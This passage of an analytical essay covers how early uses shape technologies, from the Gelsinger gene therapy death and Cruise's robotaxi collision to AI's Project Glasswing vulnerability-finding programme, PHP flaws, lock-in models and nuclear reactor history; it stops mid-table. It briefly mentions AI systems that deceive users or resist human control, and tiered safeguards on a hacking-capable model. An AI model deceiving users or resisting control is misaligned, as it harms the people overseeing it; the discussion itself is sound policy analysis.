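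The trial's purpose was to find a safe dose, and any benefit to Gelsinger would have faded within weeks. He knew this and hoped the research would eventually save babies.

The researchers first considered treating newborns with the fatal form. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at the university, advised against it because he thought the parents of a dying baby would be too desperate to give free consent. Adults in stable health could weigh the danger for themselves. A member of the federal committee that reviewed the plan thought it too risky for people who were well, but the committee approved it in 1995.

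The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then found serious faults in how the researchers had run the trial. Gelsinger's ammonia level had been above the trial's limit shortly before his infusion. Earlier participants had suffered liver reactions that should have led the researchers to pause the trial and consult the agency. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, also had a financial stake in a company that stood to profit from the institute's work.

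In January 2000 the FDA halted the institute's human trials. The National Institutes of Health also questioned researchers who had nothing to do with Gelsinger but used the same type of virus. It learned of 691 serious adverse events among their patients, of which researchers had promptly reported only 39. Many of those patients were already very ill, so the treatment had not necessarily caused the events. In March the two agencies announced closer monitoring of gene therapy trials nationwide. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital paid just over $1 million to settle the government's claims, and Wilson accepted restrictions on his human research until 2010.

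Much of this spillover was justified, because other trials used similar viruses and many researchers had failed to report problems. A regulator that punished only the University of Pennsylvania would have missed this.

Over the next decade, investors withdrew from gene therapy, companies dropped their programmes, and the field acquired a reputation for broken promises. Gelsinger's death was only one reason. By 1999 researchers had treated several thousand patients over nine years without a clear cure, and biotechnology shares crashed in the spring of 2000. The first convincing success came that April, when French doctors reported restoring the immune systems of boys born without working ones. From 2002, however, some of these boys developed leukaemia because the virus used to deliver the new gene had inserted it beside one that can cause cancer. Across the Paris and London trials, 5 of 20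 boys developed leukaemia this way and one died. The FDA suspended American trials that used similar methods. The field did not collapse, though, because researchers elsewhere kept starting new trials.

The field recovered largely by changing its tools. Wilson's laboratory switched to adeno-associated viruses, which provoke a weaker immune reaction, and discovered several new kinds. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012. In 2017 the United States approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, Luxturna, which treats a rare form of blindness. Two years later it approved Zolgensma, which uses one of the viruses from Wilson's laboratory to treat infants with spinal muscular atrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease.

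Later deaths did much less damage to the field than a similar tragedy had in 1999. In 2020 and 2021, four boys died in a trial of a gene therapy for another muscle disease. The trial stopped, but other companies carried on. Gene therapy had almost no successes in 1999, but by 2020 it had approved products and had saved children's lives, which may explain much of the difference.

### Would newborns have been a better first group?

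In hindsight, the dying newborns look like the better choice. They had something to gain, and gene therapy has since had some of its greatest successes in babies. In an early trial of Zolgensma, all 15 infants were alive and breathing without permanent ventilation at 20 months. Judging by past records, only about 8% would have been without treatment. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a disorder closely related to Gelsinger's, using a gene-editing drug they had designed for him alone.

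But those babies received much better treatments than the one available in 1999. The virus that killed Gelsinger might have killed newborns too, and doctors might have taken longer to notice. Its role in Gelsinger's death was unmistakable because he had been well. If half the babies in a trial of 18 would have died of the disease anyway, researchers would expect nine deaths, and the number would often be seven or eleven by chance. One or two deaths from the virus would have been very hard to detect.

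Enrolling newborns might therefore have protected the field's reputation but hidden the danger. Parents and the public would have found a death easier to forgive, and for the same reason researchers would have learned less from it. Caplan's worry about consent would also have remained. Newborns would have been a fairer group to enroll, since they would have had a chance of benefiting from the risk they took, but not clearly a safer or more informative one.

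The trial's own rules mattered more than the choice of group. If the researchers had stopped when earlier participants' livers reacted badly, Gelsinger would probably not have received the infusion. Starting with a different organ might also have helped. The eye needs only a tiny dose and keeps most of the virus from spreading, and doctors can treat one eye and compare it with the other. But that option was hardly available in 1999, because the experiments that restored sight to blind dogs were not published until 2001. Waiting for it would have delayed the liver trials, with no guarantee that treating the eye would work.

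### Cruise's collision and its rival

Cruise's accident in San Francisco did not bring down the rest of the robotaxi industry. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her. It then misclassified the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

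California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The department said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise, which had initially failed to disclose the dragging, had misrepresented their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In December 2024 its owner, General Motors, gave up on robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion.

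The San Francisco accident damaged Cruise rather than self-driving technology as a whole. Cruise's cars in Phoenix and Houston also stopped running because of it, while its rival Waymo kept its permits, continued to drive the same streets, and expanded. National opinion did not visibly worsen either. In AAA's early 2024 survey, 66% of drivers were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, slightly fewer than before the collision.

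This result seems to differ from the experiments, perhaps because their participants knew almost nothing about the second algorithm except that it was an algorithm. San Franciscans could watch Waymo's cars every day, and Waymo had its own safety record. People may judge a whole class by one failure mainly when they have little other information. The collision was also an unusually mild test of whether one company's failure would hurt another. A human driver had caused the first impact, the victim lived, and part of the scandal was about Cruise's honesty, which had nothing to do with Waymo's software. If a Waymo car had killed someone the same month, regulators and the public might have found it much harder to see the problem as Cruise's alone.

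California could single out Cruise because the state licensed each company separately and required each to report its collisions. Each gene therapy trial also needed approval from American officials, but after Gelsinger died in one, they could not tell which of the others were safe because most serious adverse events had not been reported.

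## Putting protective uses of AI ahead of dangerous ones

An early use of a technology can make later uses safer or more dangerous, whatever the public thinks of it. A vaccine against a new virus will save far more lives if scientists develop it before a laboratory accident releases the virus than if they develop the same vaccine afterwards.

The same could be true of AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous AI capability brings a 2% chance of catastrophe in each year before a protective tool comes into use, and a 0.2% chance in each year after. The total risk could then depend heavily on how long people have to wait for the tool once the capability arrives.

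| Years between the dangerous capability and the protective tool | Chance of catastrophe in the first ten years |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8.9% |
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 3.7% |
| 0 | 2.0% |

If the tool would otherwise arrive two years late, bringing it forward by two years cuts the risk from 5.5% to 2.0%. Delaying the dangerous capability by two years would help just as much.

Protecting against later dangers is a separate reason to put a use first, and it may favour different uses from the least controversial ones. Almost nobody objects to hospital scheduling software, but it does nothing to reduce those dangers. A model that finds flaws in software is dangerous if misused, but there is a strong case for giving it to defenders early because attackers will eventually have one too.

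### Bostrom's idea and its later versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this approach "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a profitable technology forever, but that people could influence how fast different technologies developed and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

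*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022) turned this into advice for research funders and regulators. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renamed the approach but kept its three types of risk-reducing technology. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Type | How it reduces risk | Established example | Possible AI example |
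|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | Limits the harm that another technology can do | A vaccine against an engineered virus | A tool that helps software owners repair flaws before attackers use them |
| Safety | Makes the risky technology itself less dangerous | A containment building around a reactor | A method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its users |
| Substitute | Provides a similar benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal | A narrow medical model in place of a general one that could also help make weapons |

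The approach requires people to be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects and to change when technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Their main example is low-emission energy, where scientists could identify the harm from carbon emissions and governments could subsidize cleaner alternatives. But coal plants were already running by then, so the subsidies made the alternatives available sooner, though not before coal power.

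To use this approach, a funder needs to know only that one technology would reduce a particular risk from another, and does not need a full forecast. This is fairly easy to judge for software flaws, because criminals and governments already exploit them, but much harder for dangers that no one has yet experienced, such as an AI system that resists human control. Sandbrink and colleagues present the approach as one way to generate options, which governments would then need to assess more broadly.

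### Which AI tools to speed up

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, applies this reasoning to risks that could destroy or permanently cripple humanity. It recommends speeding up three groups of AI applications.

The first group would help people understand what is coming. Good forecasting tools could warn of a dangerous technology, and an AI fact-checker that rival governments trusted might stop them from acting on false beliefs about each other.

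A second group of protective uses would help people reach agreements and keep them. Two countries might both want a treaty limiting AI development but be unwilling to let foreign inspectors into their data centres. An AI inspector could in principle check the site, report whether the country was complying, and reveal nothing else.

The remaining tools address specific dangers, and include better protection against the theft of AI models, systems that detect new pandemics, and automated research on AI safety. The order of deployment matters especially for safety research. If AI first automates research on making models more capable, the models may advance faster than the methods for controlling them. A company that automates safety research early enough may be able to solve some safety problems by using more computing power.

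Companies will build the most profitable protective tools anyway. Forethought thinks extra effort might bring an obvious product forward by only a few weeks or months, but a neglected one by years. During rapid progress, even a few months could be enough to change which capability arrives first. If a dangerous capability would otherwise arrive three months before the protection against it, speeding up the protection by four months means the protection arrives first. If the two were ten years apart, the same effort would achieve very little.

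Nobody can forecast AI capabilities to within a few months, so a funder will rarely know which situation it is in. The case for trying still holds, because protection that arrives earlier than necessary usually has little downside.

Forethought also argues that speeding up a useful tool takes less agreement than delaying a harmful one. One developer can make a capability arrive sooner by building it first, but delaying it requires every developer who is close to building it to wait. This is a strong practical reason to work on protective tools, even for someone who would prefer to slow down the dangerous ones.

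Researchers can speed up a tool's development by collecting the data needed to train it or designing tests that measure progress, and a company can reserve computing power for it. Sometimes the main obstacle has little to do with AI. For instance, an AI tool for inspecting treaty compliance is useless until governments trust it, so its developers may save more time by building that trust early than by improving the model.

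### Karnofsky's deployment problem

The choice becomes more urgent if one company gets well ahead. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the term "deployment problem" for the question of when and how a developer should deploy very powerful AI if it is unsure how safe the system is and how close its competitors are. If the developer waits for certainty, a less careful company may overtake it, but if it deploys too early, its own system may cause a disaster.

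Part of Karnofsky's answer was to use the system defensively once the developer had good reason to think it was safe. It could work on safety research, find and repair security holes, and help detect dangerous projects elsewhere. These are unlikely to be the most profitable first uses. Computing power is limited, so a developer that uses it to repair other people's software has less to sell to customers. A developer that plans to put defence first would therefore do well to decide how much computing power to reserve for it before taking on customers.

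### When protective tools add to the danger

Many protective tools also have harmful uses. A system that forecasts political events accurately could help a government avoid a war or choose the best moment to start one. Forethought acknowledges that some coordination tools could help a small group seize and keep power. A tool that lets people bind themselves to future actions could support a treaty, but could also make an extortionist's threats more credible or commit humanity to choices it later regrets.

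Work on protective tools may also speed up AI in general. Suppose a research programme brings a protective tool forward by six months and the dangerous capability it guards against forward by four. The time during which the danger exists without the protection shrinks by two months. If the figures were reversed, it would grow by two months. Even in the first case, governments have four fewer months to prepare for any danger the tool does not address. This objection is therefore strongest against broad improvements that make every model better, and it is weakest against projects such as a public dataset for pandemic monitoring.

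The third worry is that protective tools will concentrate power. This objection is hard to answer together with the one about dual use, because the surest way to keep a dangerous tool from attackers is to give it to very few people, who then have an advantage over everyone else. Software security is the best practical example of these problems, because in 2026 an AI company deliberately gave defenders a head start.

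### Differential access

Differential access is a way to deploy a dual-use tool by prioritizing certain users instead of certain uses. The more dangerous the capability, the stricter the limits on access should be. If the risk is low, the developer can open the tool to everyone and help defenders adopt it, perhaps with funding. For a more dangerous tool, the developer can check who its customers are, limit what each may do and monitor them. At the strictest level, the developer refuses almost everyone. A government might even keep such a model to itself and run simulated attacks on hospitals or banks that request them, so that these institutions learn their weaknesses without getting access to the tool.

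Refusing everyone access also has risks. Attackers may steal a model, build their own, or wait until a downloadable one is as capable, and defenders who had no access in the meantime would be unprepared for their attacks.

To choose the first users, a developer has to consider how much damage an attack on each organisation would do and whether that organisation could use the model competently and keep it secure. These considerations often conflict. For example, a town's water utility is vital to the people it serves but may have no security staff. The developer can sometimes help such organisations indirectly by giving access to the companies that write their software.

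### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic described a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a plan to withhold the model from the public and let selected organisations use it to fix important software first.

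The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Much of the internet depends on open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers maintain a lot of it.

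After about six weeks, Anthropic (2026) reported in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing*, that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had fixed 271 flaws in a single version, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations*, citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among them. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many rivals would have comparable models within six to twelve months, which put a rough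 limit on the head start.

In October Anthropic moved from choosing partners to inviting applications. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes three levels of access. The first is for defensive work such as responding to attacks. The second adds authorised tests in which a security team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The third has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of verified organisations. The original partners moved to the third level.

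Anthropic tested its safeguards on 50 cybersecurity tasks using another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users with defensive access. They blocked none for users at the second level, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without them. At that level, preventing misuse depends mainly on how well Anthropic has vetted the team and whether the team protects its account.

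OpenAI runs a similar trusted access programme, which gives vetted security professionals fuller use of its models. Developers can also separate protective uses from dangerous ones by sharing a model's results without giving customers access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. According to SecurityWeek, this lets defenders benefit from a more powerful model, Mythos 5, without being able to direct it at other targets.

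### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a repair, called a patch, and users install it. Anthropic has published figures on two separate efforts, but only one set shows how much patching and installation took place.

Glasswing partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, mostly in software they were responsible for. The figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger. But outsiders can't check how many of the flaws the partners fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own software quietly, and that outsiders can measure only Anthropic's separate scanning of open-source software.

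Anthropic keeps a public dashboard for that scanning. The May counts of reports and patches in this table come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, in which Coopersmith (2026) relayed them to a mailing list for open-source security. The November counts come from Anthropic (2026). Both months' counts cover flaws of every severity.

| Open-source scanning | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
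|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates, the number reported rose by about 150 a week and the number patched by about 23. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog. The outlook is probably somewhat better, since patches come later than reports and some reports are mistaken and need no patch.

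VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower figure, comparing the 37,966 findings with 217 fixes, or less than 0.6%. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has an interest in the subject, but its numbers come from Anthropic's own records.

Comparing the 217 fixes with the 37,966 candidates is misleading. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone had checked them. Maintainers could not fix the great majority because they had never received a report. The 217 also covers only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a list of findings it has reported or plans to report, while the dashboard's 629 includes patches by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. So 12% is a fairer estimate of the fix rate than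 0.6%, but still low for a project meant to get ahead of attackers.

Organisations that own their software seem to patch flaws much faster. In the three weeks after Claude Security became available, its users patched more than 2,100 flaws with an earlier public model, over three times the open-source total for the whole period to November. The flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

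### What maintainers receive

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said in November that Anthropic had sent the project 45 reports. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he had analysed 34 of them and concluded that 19 were not security flaws and six were real but of low severity. Maintainers have to spend time ruling out each false report. The Atlantic Council describes a wider flood of submissions from Anthropic and others, and cites Stenberg as saying that the rate of security reports had doubled in a year.

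Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are genuine, which looks hard to reconcile with Stenberg's experience, covers only the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, about a sixth of the total. The findings counted as genuine also included duplicates and flaws that the maintainer was unlikely to fix. Maintainers increasingly receive findings that no outside firm has checked. Of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, 3,225 went directly to them. Even genuine flaws may be less urgent than their labels suggest. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

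VulnCheck also misreads the 1,654 findings that Anthropic had marked as duplicates. It concludes that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, which would be worrying because attackers could be finding them too. But Anthropic's ledger uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the count reflects wasted effort and is not evidence that outsiders are catching up.

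VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws whose discovery it could attribute to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number could also mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, which was the purpose of the project. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how often attackers exploit comparable flaws that no defender found first.

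The security expert Bruce Schneier found the May results odd because almost none of the flaws had a patch. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic's response to this kind of criticism is that publishing unpatched flaws would endanger users. Instead, it publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check the full report against it. The fingerprint can prove that Anthropic had a finding on a certain date, but outsiders can't use it to judge the finding's importance before they see the full report.

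### Why the repairs lag behind

Anthropic accepts that repairs have fallen behind. In May it said it was still early in the 90 days it normally allows maintainers before publishing a flaw, and that it was probably missing some patches released without an announcement. It also said its reports were adding work to an already overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design patches.

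Checking findings before reporting them is also a bottleneck. A security firm has to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 flaws had reached maintainers through this route. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known. Anthropic said many were real flaws that it lacked the capacity to report.

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company had checked by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. In response, Anthropic launched a service that lets open-source projects ask for unchecked reports, which removes the delay by leaving the checking to maintainers. That may suit a large project with a security team, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for projects that can already keep up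 with serious reports. It would do little for a project run by two volunteers. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy commits the company to pacing its reports to what maintainers can handle, and for a project that small, this pace leaves more flaws unrepaired for longer.

Money and public coordination could help more. Anthropic has set aside a further $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers, although AI model credits do not pay wages. The White House has launched a clearinghouse to validate findings and decide which repairs come first. In July, Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how organisations handle reported flaws, questioned whether it would close the gaps that recent incidents had exposed.

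This weakens one part of the case for protective tools, because developing a protective capability sooner may take little consensus, but using it to protect people can take a lot of cooperation. One company was enough to bring forward the ability to find flaws, which is consistent with Forethought's argument. But protection from those flaws depends on thousands of maintainers and then on everyone who has to install the patches, and an attacker needs only one system that somebody forgot to update.

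AI may eventually relieve the bottleneck it created. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches and check new software before releasing it. But faulty patches can introduce new flaws, so people still have to review them.

### Who gets the head start

Glasswing also gave its first members an advantage over everyone else. Quartz (2026) describes them as about 50 large companies and organisations that manage critical digital infrastructure. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, argued that no contract should stop a member from warning others about an urgent danger. A member that learns of a flaw in widely shared software might otherwise protect itself while its smaller competitors remain exposed.

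It is sensible to begin with large organisations and to choose partners by how many people an attack would affect. A repair to a popular operating system or browser protects everyone who uses it, including people who have never heard of Glasswing. This approach leaves out people who depend on obscure or outdated software, or on software that nobody is paid to maintain.

Who makes the choice also matters. Anthropic picked the partners, set the conditions and reported the results, and several partners are important customers or competitors. At the launch, it said that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be better placed to run the work. In June, when about 200 organisations had access, it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

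### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, became a test of how much a head start helps. Researchers had noticed several bugs in 2024, but maintainers did not fix them because they did not seem exploitable. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how a team at the security company Calif, with some help from AI, later showed that attackers could use them to break into web servers.

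Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, and months of private work followed. The plan was to get patches to the biggest web hosting companies before anyone else learned of the flaws. This applied differential access to patches rather than to an AI model.

| Date in October 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 | First known attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 | News of the flaws leaks |
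| 21 | PHP releases the patches publicly, a day earlier than planned |
| Shortly afterwards | Widespread attack attempts begin |

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first exploitation attempt, which Amazon detected, came four days before the public patches. The big hosting companies had time to prepare, but for someone running a small website, the attacks began four days before the patch was available. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent release day working out whether they used PHP at all and where to find the patch.

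Whittaker thinks the secret was largely kept and probably prevented many break-ins. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, describes leaks in several places on the same day and blames them for the early release. Both accounts could be right, because a secret kept for months before leaking would still have protected the largest hosts.

How attackers knew about the flaws on 17 October matters more for the strategy. Whittaker suggests that they either found the flaws themselves or stole the details. If they found the flaws themselves, the defenders' early work was essential, since the attacks would have come anyway, and this favours finding flaws as early as possible. If they stole the details, the defenders' own research gave them the means to attack, and a longer period of private preparation would only have given thieves more time. That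 favours telling fewer people and patching faster.

The first wave of mass break-ins that Whittaker and others had expected did not come. Early patching probably helped, but the flaws were also hard to exploit, and Whittaker thinks defenders were lucky. Many servers were still unpatched at the end of October, so the danger had not passed. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

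PHP's maintainers could have had a two-year head start on a vulnerability without any help from AI. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team knew about the problem long before it became public. To get that head start, the maintainers would have needed to repair bugs that looked harmless, in a project with little money to spare. Since then, bug reports have increased, while the number of contributors has stayed about the same.

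## How early uses fix the design of later ones

The programming language PHP is attractive partly because so many websites already use it. Hosting companies support it, programmers know it, and there is plenty of free code to borrow. A technology has increasing returns when, as here, each adoption makes the next one more attractive. Because of increasing returns, a design shaped by one use can spread to later uses that it suits less well, and then become too hard to replace.

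Early uses fix later designs partly through learning, because engineers improve a design by building and running it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved once real designs had spent time in the air. Networks add to the effect, since a railway that uses the same gauge (the distance between the rails) as its neighbours can run trains straight through. Equipment that has to work together also preserves early designs. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, points out that railways almost never replace their track and their trains at the same time, so whichever they replace has to fit the one they keep. More than half of the world's railway routes still use a gauge that George Stephenson took from coal tramways near Newcastle, although most engineers have favoured a wider one.

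Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive because builders use the best dam sites first. Arthur expected technologies like this to share a market, with no single winner.

### Arthur's model

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that when two designs with increasing returns compete for the same customers, small chance events can lock an economy in to one of them. The winner is not necessarily the better design, and ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily dislodge it.

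Suppose designs A and B compete for customers who arrive one at a time, in random order. Half of them value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value them the other way round. Each earlier adopter of a design adds 0.1 to its value for everyone who comes later. At first, people choose their favourite. But if A happens to get 20 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 2, which cancels the other group's preference for B. After one more adopter, everyone chooses A from then on.

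| A's lead over B, in adopters | Gain from choosing A, for people who like A | Gain from choosing A, for people who like B | Chance that A takes the rest of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | −1 | 74% |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 100% |
| 50 | 7 | 3 | 100% |

With each arrival, the lead is equally likely to go up or down by one, until one design is 21 ahead. If people stick to their favourite when the two designs are equally good for them, the chance that A wins is (A's lead + 21) / 42. This follows from the analysis in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, after correcting a formula that swaps the two designs. Starting from a lead of zero, the contest lasts 441 adopters on average, which is very early in a market of millions. If a single large customer bought 21 units of A before anyone else arrived, A would be certain to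 win.

Once A is 50 ahead, a subsidy of 2 for B would not change anybody's choice. A subsidy a little above 3 would win over the people who like B, and one above 7 would win over everyone and start to drive A out. Arthur therefore thought that governments would find it very difficult to keep two such technologies in balance. The task also gets harder with time, because in Arthur's model the cost of leaving a technology rises with every adoption. In Acemoglu and Lensman's adoption model, the chance of getting stuck with a technology is fixed.

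Neither design is better overall in this example, so it hardly matters to society which one wins. Arthur also considered a case in which it does matter. Suppose everyone values A at 10 and B at only 4 at first, but each person who adopts A raises its value to later adopters by 0.1, while each person who adopts B raises its value by 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever chooses B. If 100 people adopt A, they receive 1,495 in total. If they had all chosen B, they would have received 1,885.

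### When a bad first result ends the trials

The economist Robin Cowan described another way a worse design can win. Buyers often do not know how good a new design is until they try it. An unlucky early result can put them off, and then nobody collects the evidence that would have changed their minds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone knows design A works 60% of the time. Design B is new and equally likely to be good, working 90% of the time, or bad, working 40% of the time. B's expected success rate is 65%, so the first buyer tries it. If it fails, the chance that B is good falls from 50% to 14%, its expected success rate falls to 47%, and every later buyer chooses A. Later buyers would also choose A if B succeeded once and then failed. So even if B is good, there is a 19% chance that buyers give up on it within two trials.

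A central planner who cared about later buyers would try B a few more times, but would have to stop eventually and could also stop too soon. Learning by doing makes the problem worse, because A keeps improving while nobody is working on B. In the simulations for Cowan's dissertation, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, stronger learning effects made the market settle earlier and more likely to choose the inferior design.

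### From submarines to power stations

Cowan's main example was nuclear power. Most of the world's reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core. The first big customer for this design was the US Navy, whose needs were quite different from a power company's. Di Nucci (2019), in *From Military to Early Civilian Applications*, describes how engineers struggled to design a reactor that would fit inside a submarine's hull and produce enough power to drive the submarine. They solved the problem by cooling the core with water under high pressure.

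The manufacturer Westinghouse completed a prototype reactor in 1953, and the submarine *Nautilus* received its reactor the next year. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, made by General Electric, in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*. The sodium-cooled reactor had persistent trouble with its steam equipment, and the Navy chose the *Nautilus* type as its standard. By 1962 the Navy had 26 nuclear submarines in service and was building 30 more.

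Large-scale government funding for civilian nuclear power stations followed President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953. Cowan argued in a 1990 study that the government rushed the light-water reactor, a submarine design, into civilian use because, during the Cold War, it cared more about demonstrating a peaceful use of the atom than about finding the most efficient reactor. Researchers were considering about 100 kinds of reactor in 1955, but by the time power companies were ready to buy, makers of light-water reactors had years of naval experience and makers of the alternatives were only starting to learn. Even GE, whose own submarine reactor had failed, learned enough from the naval programme to sell light-water reactors.

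Cowan also thought there were basic scientific and engineering reasons to believe that other designs might have been better if they had received as much development. This is physically plausible, since gas-cooled reactors can run hotter than water-cooled ones and so turn more of their heat into electricity. Heavy-water reactors, which use a rarer form of water, can run on natural uranium and avoid the expense of enriching it. However, heavy water is itself expensive, and a design with one advantage would not necessarily have produced the cheapest electricity. We can't check which design would have, because they never received equal development.

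### How fair were the government's trials?

The US government did compare reactor designs. From 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, helped utilities build demonstration plants of several types. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history written for the US Department of Energy, concludes that light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in both the experiments and the demonstrations, which would mean the alternatives lost because they performed worse.

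There were few chances to test the rival designs, though. Of the 13 completed plants that Gillespie and colleagues list under the programme, eight used light water, and each of the other designs was used in one.

| Design | Demonstration plant | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium-graphite | Hallam, 1962 | Equipment failures. The Commission abandoned the design in 1964 |
| Fast breeder | Fermi, 1963 | Repeated delays, then a core meltdown in 1966 |
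| Organic-moderated | Piqua, 1963 | Started up two years after completion. The Commission ended its support the same year |
| Heavy-water | Carolinas-Virginia Tube Reactor, 1963 | Delays and operating problems |
| High-temperature gas-cooled | Peach Bottom, 1967 | Opened four years after the first commercial order for a light-water plant |

Some of these failures look like Cowan's unlucky first trials. Hallam was supposed to build on a successful experimental reactor, but its engineers changed the design significantly, which caused many of its problems. At Fermi, the Commission signed a contract even though its own safety committee had advised doing more research first. A good design could easily fail under those conditions.

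But the three sodium-cooled reactors, in the *Seawolf*, at Hallam and at Fermi, all had serious trouble. This suggests that sodium was difficult to work with, and the Commission was probably right to prefer water at the time. Cowan's argument is stronger for gas and heavy water, because the Commission could learn very little from one plant of each type. The trials also could not separate the quality of the light-water design from engineers' extra practice with it. A utility choosing a reactor in 1963 did not need to separate them, since it would benefit from the practice either way. The distinction matters more to a government deciding which designs to develop.

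### Seventy gigawatts on order

In 1963 GE began selling light-water plants on "turnkey" contracts, under which the utility paid a fixed price for a finished power station. Westinghouse soon did the same. Both companies lost a lot of money on the 14 plants they sold this way, but utilities concluded from the low prices that nuclear power was ready. In the year and a half after the offers ended, utilities ordered another 44 plants without a fixed price.

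Utilities ordered nuclear plants without knowing what a full-scale plant would cost to build or run. They had ordered 70 gigawatts of capacity, roughly 70 large reactors, before the first full-scale commercial plants came online in the late 1960s. About 45 utilities had built or ordered a nuclear plant before Oyster Creek, the first that a utility ordered without government finance, started up in 1969.

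Utilities badly underestimated the cost. The table gives the average cost of plants per kilowatt of capacity, by the year construction began, apparently in 1982 dollars.

| Construction began | Estimate at the start | Final cost | Final cost as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
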